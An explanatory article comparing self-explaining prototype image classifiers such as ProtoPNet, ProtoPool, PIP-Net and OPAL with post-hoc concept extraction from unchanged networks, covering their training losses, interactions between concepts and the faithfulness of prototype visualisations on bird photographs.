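# Self-explaining prototype networks and post-hoc explanation of an unchanged network: whether the learned concepts and their interactions differ

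## What is being compared

A prototype network is an image classifier that computes its answer by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples learned during training. In post-hoc explanation, a researcher takes a classifier that has already been trained and, without changing it, searches its internal activity for patterns that account for its answers. Both classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numerical settings of these calculations, called weights, until the network classifies most of a set of labelled pictures correctly.

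Both approaches give a person a list of visual patterns and an account of how those patterns add up to a decision. Even if a prototype network and an ordinary network score about the same on the same test pictures, their lists could describe different ways of solving the task. Whether they do depends partly on what "the same concepts" means.

### One photograph through a classifier

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, the prototype network on which most later designs build, using a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a small North American bird that is easy to confuse with Brewer's sparrow. An ordinary classifier processes such a photograph in two stages. First, the encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns the pixels into a grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers). This grid is the encoder's representation of the photograph, called its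 embedding. In the paper's set-up, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell.

The head, the last part of the classifier, turns the embedding into one score per species. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, write a common form of it compactly. Each species has a weight vector $v$ of the same length as the feature vectors. The head multiplies $v$ with the vector $x_i$ in each cell, number by number, sums the products, and averages the results over the 49 cells:

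$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} x_i \cdot v$$

The species with the highest score is the answer. Nothing in this calculation carries a label such as "beak" or "wing".

Each cell of the grid sits over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the cell's vector can depend on much more of the image than that square. The region of the input that can influence the vector is its receptive field. This region grows with every layer that mixes neighbouring positions, and in a deep encoder it may cover most of the image. The vector of a cell over the sparrow's head can therefore carry information about the wing, or about the twig under the bird.

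A concept is a recurring pattern that a network represents and that can affect its output. The pale stripe above the sparrow's eye and the bars on its wing could each be a concept. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes a concept as what a group of examples has in common, such as the trunk, branches and leaves in pictures of trees. A pattern such as a buff patch beside a dark edge can be a concept even if people have no name for it. People can also name the wrong pattern. In the paper's example, two objects are both red and round, and a person may suppose that the colour makes them similar when the model's measure of similarity depends on the shape.

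A prototype is a vector in the embedding that represents a typical example or part, and the network compares inputs with it. For the sparrow, it might be the feature vector of a head in one of the training photographs. A prototype network measures the distance from this vector to the vector in each of the 49 cells, converts the smallest distance into a similarity score, and passes the score to the network's output head, which computes a weighted sum. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the photograph scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-colored sparrow, the correct species, and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

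Finding a prototype is not enough to identify a concept. A match between a patch and a prototype does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out in *This looks like what?*, their survey of these models.

Concepts can also affect a score jointly. An interaction is the part of the joint effect of two or more concepts that is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the eye stripe alone raises the score for clay-colored sparrow by 1, the wing bars alone raise it by 1, and the two together raise it by 3. The separate effects add up to 2, so the interaction is 1. In general, for two concepts $a$ and $b$,

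$$I(a,b) = f(a \text{ and } b) - f(a \text{ only}) - f(b \text{ only}) + f(\text{neither}),$$

where $f$ is the score. Some models display such terms openly. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe additive models whose output is a constant, plus one function for each feature, plus one function for each pair of features. Anyone can plot the pair functions and inspect them. In a deep image classifier most of the mixing happens inside the encoder, where no such plot is available.

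Birds recur in this literature because the usual test set is CUB-200-2011, whose full name *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives as Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011. It contains labelled photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird. Telling these species apart often depends on small parts, such as a head stripe or a wing bar, so the set suits methods that explain by parts.

### Building the explanation in, or adding it afterwards

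Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, treat the two approaches as rival schools. One holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as any other. The other holds that a black box (a model whose workings no person can follow) is difficult but not impossible to explain, and that models that don't have to be explainable by design will be more widely useful.

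*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-interpretable networks, which include prototype networks, as those that produce a prediction and its explanation together, from their own internal quantities. A post-hoc method instead needs a separate explainer that works on a finished model. Gao and colleagues offer a sharper test, in which an explanation is built in if its components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A prototype passes this test because altering the stored vector of the sparrow's head changes the species scores. A heat map computed from a frozen network (one whose weights stay fixed) fails, since deleting the map doesn't change any classification.

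Heat maps are the best-known kind of post-hoc explanation, but as Tan and colleagues put it, they show "where" and not "what". A map can show that the region around the sparrow's head mattered without showing which feature of the head mattered. Rudin, in the paper discussed in the next part, gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky. The maps of evidence for "husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially alike, because both pick out the edges of the dog. Concept extraction is the branch of post-hoc explanation that tries to identify the "what", so it is the natural one to compare with prototypes.

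Madsen and colleagues note that the built-in approach also has a gap, because designers often constrain only part of the model, and they name prototype networks among the examples. The head of such a network is easy to follow, but the encoder underneath is as opaque as any other. Their warning comes from attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to positions in a text. People could read the weights and took them to show which words mattered, but the layers below had already mixed the words together, so a weight on a position was not necessarily a weight on the word there. Readers can misinterpret a grid cell with a large receptive field in the same way, because its contents can depend on parts of the image outside its own position.

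### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into the model. By "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the first. She argues that if the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the original, so an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

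Rudin's more important objection is that two models can produce similar outputs through different computations. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce fairly well the scores of one that uses age and criminal history but not race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, depends on race only through such correlations.

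Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, including in computer vision, where her example is prototype networks. Her technical reason is a conjecture that the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one, probably contains an interpretable model when the set is large. People still dispute her claim about accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a 2026 paper, compares a black box plus explanations with an interpretable additive model, and its discussion treats the result as evidence against Rudin, though not conclusive evidence. The comparison does not involve prototype networks.

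The argument applies only partly to concept extraction, which works on activations inside the network and need not build an imitation of it. Tan and colleagues, for instance, split the weight vector $v$ of a species into several part vectors that add up to exactly $v$. This leaves the scores unchanged, so the claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere does not hold, at least for the head. The objection about incompleteness still applies, because the split does not explain how the encoder produced the features.

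The reply to Rudin is that a retrained model is a different model, so its explanation may be faithful to its own computation without showing how the original worked. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) make this point most clearly in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, although they were describing their own method, not answering her. They keep a trained encoder unchanged, cluster each class's embeddings, use the cluster centres as prototypes, and replace the head with a rule that assigns an image to the class of its nearest prototype. They still decline to call the result a post-hoc explanation because it is "another model" that computes its predictions from prototypes the original never contained. Most prototype networks differ even more from the original because their training also changes the encoder.

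Rudin's COMPAS example supports the reply. If two models can give similar outputs from different features, so can a prototype network and its opaque counterpart, an ordinary network with the same encoder design and training data but no prototype layer. The prototypes are therefore weak evidence about the opaque network.

She could accept all this, because her advice is to discard the black box. Whether the difference matters depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital choosing a new system may not care how the network it rejected would have worked. An auditor who must say why a deployed network gave a certain answer has to explain that network, and so does a researcher who studies what ordinary training produces. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a related distinction between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it models. Someone who wants to learn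 about sparrows, for example, might be able to use either network's concepts.

### What "the same concepts" can mean

The weakest sense is *shared information*. Two networks share information about eye stripes if a researcher can tell from either network's embedding whether the bird has a stripe. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the concept from the embedding. Gao and colleagues note that a probe finds a correlation and does not establish that the network uses that information.

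A stronger sense is *matching directions*. A unit is one of the numbers in a feature vector, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. Training assigns units in no particular order, so unit 40 of one network has no special relation to unit 40 of another. Two directions match if their values rise and fall together over the same photographs. A probe that is a weighted sum always yields some direction, so if probe directions counted, networks with shared information would almost always have matching directions too. Matching directions is therefore a stronger claim only if the directions can be identified in each network without the labels, whether as single units, as prototypes, or as patterns that a method extracts from the activations alone.

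The sense that bears on explanation is *shared use*, in which both networks rely on the concept to compute the class score. Testing for it requires removing or changing the concept, in the picture or in the embedding, and recording whether the score changes. Gao and colleagues regard such interventions as stronger evidence than correlations, but note that many small local effects are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

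Two networks can be alike in one of these senses and very different in another, as a toy example shows. Let $h$ be 1 if a bird has the head pattern of a clay-colored sparrow and 0 if not, and define $w$ in the same way for the wing bars. Networks A and B both have an embedding of two units, $h$ and $w$. A's classification head uses only $h$, and B's uses only $w$. In the test set, every clay-colored sparrow has both marks and every other bird has neither.

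| Photograph | $h$ | $w$ | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another species | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing bars painted over | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks classify every bird in the test set the same way. Their units match one to one, and a probe can recover both marks from either embedding, given some extra photographs in which the marks occur separately. However, the networks use none of the same concepts, and only the altered photograph in the last row shows this difference.

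A small change to B also removes the matching units. Suppose its two units are $h+w$ and $h-w$, and its head takes half their difference, which is again $w$. Every score stays the same, and a probe can still recover $h$ as half the sum of the units, but neither unit now corresponds to a single mark.

Two networks can use the same marks but combine them differently. For example, network C might score a bird by the average of $h$ and $w$, and network D by their product. Both networks use both marks and agree with A and B on the whole test set. By the formula above, the interaction between the marks is 0 in C and 1 in D. Painting over the wing bars halves the sparrow's score in C and reduces it to zero in D.

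## How a prototype network learns its concepts

ProtoPNet begins as an ordinary image classifier. Chen and colleagues took encoders from three standard families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the usual head with two small extra encoder layers, a layer of prototypes and a new head. They then trained the network on bird photographs cropped to the box around each bird. The only label was the species name, so nothing in the training data marked where the birds' heads or wings were.

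### From a photograph to a species score

The two extra layers recombine the numbers in each grid cell's vector without using values from other cells, so they do not enlarge the receptive field. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A prototype is the size of one cell, $1 \times 1 \times D$, where $D$ is the length of the feature vectors, so the network can compare it with any cell. Each species has ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species.

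For the vector $z_i$ in cell $i$ and the prototype $p_j$, the prototype layer first computes the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert z_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

It then converts the distance into a similarity:

$$s_{ij} = \log \frac{d_{ij}+1}{d_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. Max pooling keeps the highest similarity in the grid, $s_j = \max_i s_{ij}$, and discards the rest. The head's weighted sum then gives the score of species $k$:

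$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

A last step, softmax, turns the scores of all species into probabilities that add up to 1.

Small invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the grid has four cells, each vector has two numbers, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. There are three prototypes: the head of a clay-colored sparrow at (0.8, 0.2), its wing at (0.3, 0.6), and the head of a Brewer's sparrow at (0.9, 0.6). The squared distances are:

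| Cell vector | Clay-colored head | Clay-colored wing | Brewer's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The smallest distances in the three columns are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, which give similarities of 3.92, 3.03 and 1.92. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The score for clay-colored sparrow is 3.92 + 3.03 − 0.5 × 1.92, or about 6.0. The score for Brewer's sparrow is 1.92 − 0.5 × (3.92 + 3.03), or about −1.6.

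The logarithm makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. If the wing's distance fell from 0.04 to 0.01, its similarity would rise by 0.89. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would add only 0.15, even though it is more than three times as large.

In an example reported by Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499. Multiplied by the prototype's weight of 1.180, the match added 7.669 points to the species' score. The total score was 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

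This calculation already favours different features from those that suit the ordinary head described earlier. That head averages over all 49 cells, so a faint pattern spread across the whole bird can decide the answer. In ProtoPNet each prototype takes its value from one cell, which favours an encoder that gathers the evidence into a few cells. The ordinary head also gives a higher score to a longer vector in the right direction, whereas a distance measure gives the highest score to a vector equal to the prototype and a lower score to one that overshoots it.

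### Training the encoder and the prototypes together

Training has three stages, and only the first changes the encoder. In that stage gradient descent, which alters weights in small steps that lower a loss, adjusts the encoder and the prototypes at the same time. The loss has three terms, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ setting the balance between them:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2\, \text{Sep}$$

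The cross-entropy term is the usual classifier loss, and it is large when the network gives the correct species a low probability. In ordinary training, the encoder and the head adapt to each other under this loss. ProtoPNet's head keeps its weights fixed at 1 and −0.5 throughout the first stage, so the encoder has to place its features near the right prototypes to lower the loss.

The other two terms are averages over the $n$ training photographs:

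$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{photos}} \min_{j\,\in\,\text{own species}} \min_i d_{ij}, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{photos}} \min_{j\,\in\,\text{other species}} \min_i d_{ij}$$

The cluster term is the smallest distance between any cell and any prototype of the correct species, which is 0.01 in the sparrow example. Training reduces this distance, pulling the closest cell and prototype together. An ordinary linear classifier only requires vectors to fall on the right side of a boundary, so they can vary widely in directions that don't affect its output. The cluster term counts that variation as distance. If a change in lighting moves the vector for the sparrow's head away from its prototype, the loss rises, so training pushes the encoder to drop lighting information that ordinary training could leave in place.

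The separation term is the negative of the smallest distance to a prototype of a wrong species, so training makes that distance larger. In the example, the closest such prototype is the head of the Brewer's sparrow, at a distance of 0.16, so the term is −0.16. The separation term discourages prototypes for features that several species share. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, two North American birds that are both mainly yellow. An ordinary encoder can represent yellow plumage once, and its head can use it for both species. In ProtoPNet, a yellow-feather prototype of one warbler would also match photographs of the other, which would raise both the separation term and the cross-entropy. This encourages the encoder to represent the two yellows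 differently, or to rely on markings that the species do not share. ProtoPNet may therefore use two concepts, or none, where the opaque counterpart uses one.

Neither term requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from one another. The cluster term is small as long as each photograph closely matches at least one prototype of its species. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of ten prototypes lie on nearly identical wing patterns. The number of prototypes therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many concepts the network has learned.

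The design alone does not show how much these pressures change the encoder. If the opaque counterpart starts from the same ImageNet weights, the two encoders may still have much in common after training on birds. Max pooling also limits the pressure from the prototypes' scores because, as Rymarczyk and colleagues point out, it passes the training signal only to the best-matching part of the image.

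### Projection and the refitting of the head

Gradient descent can leave a prototype at a point that matches no real photograph exactly. The second stage, projection, moves each prototype to the nearest feature vector from the training photographs of its own species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \text{the } z \text{ that minimises } \lVert z - p_j\rVert, \text{ over all cells of that species' photographs}$$

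Each prototype is now the encoding of an actual patch, and Chen and colleagues display that patch to show what the prototype represents. However, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the regions highlighted by earlier designs are misleading. Projection does not change the encoder, so it can affect the embedding only if training returns to the first stage, which Chen and colleagues allow. The encoder then adapts to prototypes that start from real patches.

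Moving the prototypes could change the classifications, and Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. Suppose that the prototypes move only a little and that each keeps the same nearest cell. With ten prototypes per species, the score of the correct species then falls by at most

$$\Delta = 10 \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. The score of any wrong species rises by at most the same amount, so the answer stays the same if the top two scores are at least $2\Delta$ apart. The product inside the logarithm always lies between 2 and 2.25, which puts the required gap between 13.9 and 16.2 points. The two woodpecker totals above differ by 15.85, so even a fairly clear case sits near the limit. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0, whereas the first stage uses 1 and −0.5. It gives a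 reason to keep the clusters tight, but it offers no guarantee for photographs on which the network is less certain.

The third stage refits the head while the encoder and the prototypes stay frozen. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the weights between prototypes and species other than their own. The penalty pushes those weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a clay-colored sparrow because it lacks the head of a Brewer's sparrow". With the negative weights at 0, the scores in the invented example become 6.95 and 1.92.

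This last stage does not change the embedding. It can still change which concepts the network uses, because a prototype whose weight for a species falls to 0 no longer affects that species' score.

### Keeping the prototypes of one species apart

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, deal with overlapping prototypes by adding a loss. Their design, TesNet, represents the concepts of a species by vectors of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix $B_c$. The loss is

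$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_c \lVert B_c B_c^{\top} - I \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is zero only if every two vectors of the same species are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. A further loss pushes apart the subspaces of different species, a subspace being the set of all weighted combinations of one species' vectors.

TesNet also measures a match by the dot product of patch and concept vector, as an ordinary head does. Wang and colleagues argue that measuring distance to a prototype implicitly assumes a simple bell-shaped cluster around it, which they consider wrong for complex data. They found that ProtoPNet's concept vectors were correlated, while TesNet's were close to orthogonal.

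Orthogonality prevents the ten concept vectors from being copies of one another, but it does not guarantee that they match ten different parts of the bird. A patch with the vector (0.7, 0.7) has a dot product of 0.7 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the same piece of wing can be the best match for two orthogonal concepts.

Lin and Wright try to get the variety from the architecture. Their design, DAPL, inserts an attention layer between the encoder and the prototypes. The layer has ten parallel attention heads (unrelated to the classifier's head), each of which produces its own version of the grid. The network compares each species' first prototype only with the first version, its second prototype only with the second, and so on. But an attention layer lets each position draw on all the others, so a vector that matches a beak prototype may carry information from anywhere in the picture.

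The concepts a prototype network learns depend on its training losses as well as its architecture. DAPL keeps ProtoPNet's losses and adds two more. One favours matches between each attention head and its assigned prototypes over matches with other prototypes. The other uses an outline of the bird to penalise matches on the background. Lin and Wright introduce a diversity score that falls when prototypes overlap on the same part or concentrate on a few parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152, DAPL without the background penalty 0.277, and DAPL with it 0.427. The penalty raised the score by 0.150, slightly more than the 0.125 gained from all the other changes together.

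Lin and Wright's tests also suggest that some background is useful for classification. Accuracy was highest when the penalty allowed a moderate amount of background, and very strict settings lowered it. They attribute this drop to the loss of valid features at the bird's edge. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to ignore background cues, so such a penalty may remove concepts that the opaque counterpart uses.

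### Sharing prototypes between species

ProtoPool, designed by Rymarczyk and colleagues, drops the rule that each prototype belongs to one species. Instead, the 200 bird species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool. These probabilities start at about 0.005 each. During training, a method called Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates them until one prototype has a probability close to 1. An extra loss keeps two slots of the same species from ending up with the same prototype.

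In the ProtoPool paper's example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for the head and wings. Sharing reverses ProtoPNet's pressure against common features because, with so few prototypes, one that serves several species is more useful than one that serves only one. ProtoPool's concepts may therefore be closer than ProtoPNet's to those of an ordinary encoder, which can also reuse a feature across classes.

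ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to a "focal" version, which is the highest similarity in the grid minus the average over the grid. In one illustration the maximum is 6.10 and the average 0.52, so the result is 5.58. A prototype that matches every cell equally well gets 0. This favours small, distinctive marks over patterns that fill the picture, and it sends a training signal to all cells instead of only the best-matching one.

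ProtoTree also shares its prototypes, but it arranges them as a decision tree. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, describes the result as a chain of tests in which, for example, a picture with a pointed beak and a crested head is identified as bird A. A test near the top of the tree has to divide large groups of species, so a good prototype there is a feature that many species have and many others lack. ProtoPNet's separation term would penalise such a prototype because many species share it.

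A tree can also classify an image by which features are absent. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a bird as a sparrow because the picture contains no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other birds lack these too. The prototypes on that path show features the sparrow doesn't have, so a list of them reveals little about which of the sparrow's own features the network uses.

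### Learning parts before labels

In all the losses so far, class labels determine which patches should be similar. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using cartoon pictures of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. Since the sun and the dog lead to the same label, a network trained only to separate happy from sad could learn a single prototype for both, though a person would see them as two concepts.

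PIP-Net therefore begins without labels. It has no separate prototype vectors: each number in a cell's feature vector stands for one prototype, and a softmax makes the numbers in a cell add up to 1. With a common encoder called ConvNeXt-Tiny, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses in a comparison on chest X-rays, there are 768 prototypes. For each picture, the training procedure makes two altered versions that a person would still consider alike. The alignment loss then compares the vectors $z'$ and $z''$ of the same patch in the two versions:

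$$L_A = -\text{average of } \log(z' \cdot z'') \text{ over all cells}$$

The loss is 0 only if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. With two prototypes, a patch that is (0.5, 0.5) in both versions has a loss of 0.69, even though the versions agree. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the network to assign each patch to a single prototype, as well as to make the versions agree.

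A network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch in every picture to one prototype. To prevent this, a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of training pictures:

$$L_T = -\text{average of } \log\big(\tanh(\textstyle\sum_b p_b) + \epsilon\big) \text{ over all prototypes}$$

Here $p_b$ is the prototype's highest value in picture $b$. The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. The loss is 0.27 when the prototype's total presence in the batch is 1, and almost 0 when the total is 3, so common patterns such as sky can stay more common than others.

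PIP-Net learns the classes only after this pretraining. The second stage adds a classification loss to the other two losses, which trains the head while still adjusting the encoder. The head's weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can raise a class's score but not lower it. Nauta and colleagues report that over 99% of these weights can be zero.

During pretraining, the encoder learns to treat patches as similar when they share features that persist through alterations chosen by the designer. If these include colour shifts, the encoder learns to disregard colour shifts of that size, even where they would help an ordinary classifier. The choice of alterations is meant to bring the concepts closer to human judgement, but it succeeds only in part. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, users often encounter prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

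### Fixing the prototypes in advance

In most of these designs, the encoder has to move towards prototypes that are also moving. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) see this as the main reason for the many training stages and extra losses. Their network, also called OPAL, keeps its prototypes fixed. It gives each species its own five channels, or numbers, in every feature vector, so 200 bird species need 1,000 channels. Each channel is a prototype. Geometrically, the prototypes are the axes of the embedding, so they are orthogonal from the start.

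As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete within each cell, and max pooling keeps the highest value of each channel. OPAL scales the resulting vector of 1,000 values to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each species, where that species' five channels are equal and all others are 0. Because the vector and the targets all have length 1, the nearest target is the one whose five channels have the largest sum. The encoder learns from cross-entropy alone, in a single stage and without projection. No single training patch defines a prototype, so its meaning has to come from the patches that activate it.

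The equal targets encourage a species to use all five of its channels. Concentrating the same total length in one channel instead of spreading it over five reduces the match with the target by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, to about 45%. The equal targets alone were not enough to make the prototypes peak in different cells. Carretero and colleagues measured how often a species' prototypes peaked in the same cell, on a scale from 0% (all in different cells) to 100% (all in one). On the bird pictures, this overlap was 77.3% without competition between channels and 1.7% with it. Different cells can still have largely the same receptive field, so the low overlap does not prove that the five prototypes represent different features.

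OPAL also restricts shared features the most of these designs. If a yellow patch fits ten species equally well, none of them can receive more than 0.1 from it in any channel, because the channels in its cell must add up to 1. Details that single out one species are much more useful to the encoder. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of sharing can be restrictive when features recur across classes.

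They see the ability to shape the features as an advantage over post-hoc methods, which "explain a representation they cannot reshape". But this ability also makes OPAL's channels less likely to describe its opaque counterpart, which was trained without reserving any part of the embedding for a single species.

### Concept weights that depend on the picture

In ProtoPNet, the weight between a prototype and a species is the same for every picture once training ends. In an earlier design, the self-explaining neural network (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a concept's weight can vary from picture to picture. As Wang and colleagues describe it, SENN learns its concepts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and gives each concept a relevance score. Because of the autoencoder, the concepts must also retain enough of the picture to rebuild it, including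 details that a classifier could discard.

SENN's relevance scores depend on the input. With $h_i(x)$ for the strength of concept $i$ in picture $x$ and $\theta_i(x)$ for its relevance, the contrast with ProtoPNet is:

$$\text{SENN: } \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x) \qquad\qquad \text{ProtoPNet: } \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x)$$

Both are sums, but SENN's can contain an interaction that its explanations don't show. Suppose the eye stripe of the clay-colored sparrow has a relevance of 1 in a picture without wing bars and 2 in a picture with them, while the wing bars always have a relevance of 1. The scores are the same as in the earlier example (1 for either mark alone, 3 for both), with an interaction of 1. The explanation of any single picture lists two contributions that add up to the score, but doesn't show that the wing bars raised the relevance of the stripe. To find that out, a researcher has to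 compare the stripe's relevance across many pictures or study the part of the network that computes it.

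## Whether prototype pictures show what the network responds to

People judge a prototype by its picture, but the network computes only with its vector. Suppose the picture for a sparrow prototype shows the wing, but the vector responds to the stripe on the head. If the opaque counterpart also uses the head stripe, comparing pictures will make the networks seem to use different concepts when they share one. If the counterpart uses the wing bars, the networks will seem to share a concept when they don't. Researchers therefore need to check that each picture shows what its vector responds to before they compare concepts.

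A prototype picture may highlight the wrong pixels, or the right ones without showing which of their properties matters to the network. A better display can correct either fault without changing the network. But the network may also have learned a pattern that no person would pick out, such as traces of image compression, and changing that requires different training.

### How an enlarged map can miss the evidence

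ProtoPNet compares a prototype with all 49 cells of the grid, which gives a small map of 49 similarities. To draw the picture, the software enlarges this map to the size of the photograph by cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the cells. It then keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values and crops the photograph around them. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. ProtoTree, the decision-tree design, sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map. Each network uses its own procedure to draw both the prototype and the matching patch in a new photograph.

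The procedure assumes that a cell's vector describes the pixels under that cell. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) object in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that this ignores the cell's receptive field, which ProtoPNet's code calculates but never uses. Suppose the encoder has carried information about the sparrow's head stripe into a cell over the breast, and that cell gives the best match. The picture will show the breast, even though painting over the breast would hardly change the similarity and painting over the stripe would greatly reduce it.

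In their main experiment, they deleted the pixels that a display method ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the photograph. After each step, they recorded how much of the similarity remained at the original best-matching cell. If the highlighted pixels matter, the area under the curve of remaining similarity is small. The reported scores fit a scale on which 200 would mean that deletion had no effect, with 100% of the similarity remaining over the whole 2% range.

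Xu-Darme and colleagues compared enlarged maps with two methods that trace the similarity back through the encoder. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the similarity responds to small changes in each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the photograph. Srishti Gautam and others developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which passes the similarity score back to the pixels layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide it among each layer's inputs while preserving the total. PRP adapts an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, by adding a rule for the layer that computes similarities.

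These are the scores for the pictures of the prototypes, with a ResNet-50 encoder (lower is better):

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 78 | 74 | 62 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 91 | 68 | 61 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 196 | 181 | 153 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 192 | 175 | 150 |

Deleting what the enlarged map highlighted made almost no difference for ProtoTree. The gap between methods was smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird, so even an imprecise map would highlight something relevant. PRP did best in every row, but SmoothGrad scored slightly better in a further test of ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder.

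The choice of display also changed which parts of the photograph the network seemed to use. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a picture as missing the bird if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fell on the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching test patches missed the bird. With PRP, the figure was 0.5% for both, which is only one prototype. Someone who trusted the enlarged maps would have concluded that ProtoTree relied heavily on the background, and might then have reported a false difference between ProtoTree and an ordinary network. The criterion is lenient, since a picture with 90% of its highlighted pixels on the background still counts as showing the bird, but it applies equally to both methods.

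In ProtoPNet with the VGG-19 encoder, PRP lowered the share of prototypes that missed the bird only from 15.4% to 10%. For the prototypes that still missed, the background is more likely to be part of what the network learned. An imprecise map can also hide a network's dependence on something irrelevant. Gautam and others found that ProtoPNet's pictures sometimes concealed its use of a mark, such as a watermark, that happened to accompany one class.

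The region that affects the similarity score can be much smaller than the full receptive field. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the photograph, ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost most of its similarity before 2% of the pixels were deleted. ProtoTree, and ProtoPNet with VGG-19, lost most of theirs after about 7%. Locating that region still requires a method that follows the encoder's computation, unless the encoder has a small receptive field by design, as in the later Proto-BagNets. ProtoPool and TesNet reuse ProtoPNet's display code, so their published pictures could have the same fault.

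### Car parts as bird prototypes

Even a correctly placed patch may reveal little about the vector it represents. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) demonstrates this by attacking ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer. Such an encoder divides the photograph into patches, and each patch's vector can depend on all the other patches. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT projects its prototypes onto training patches.

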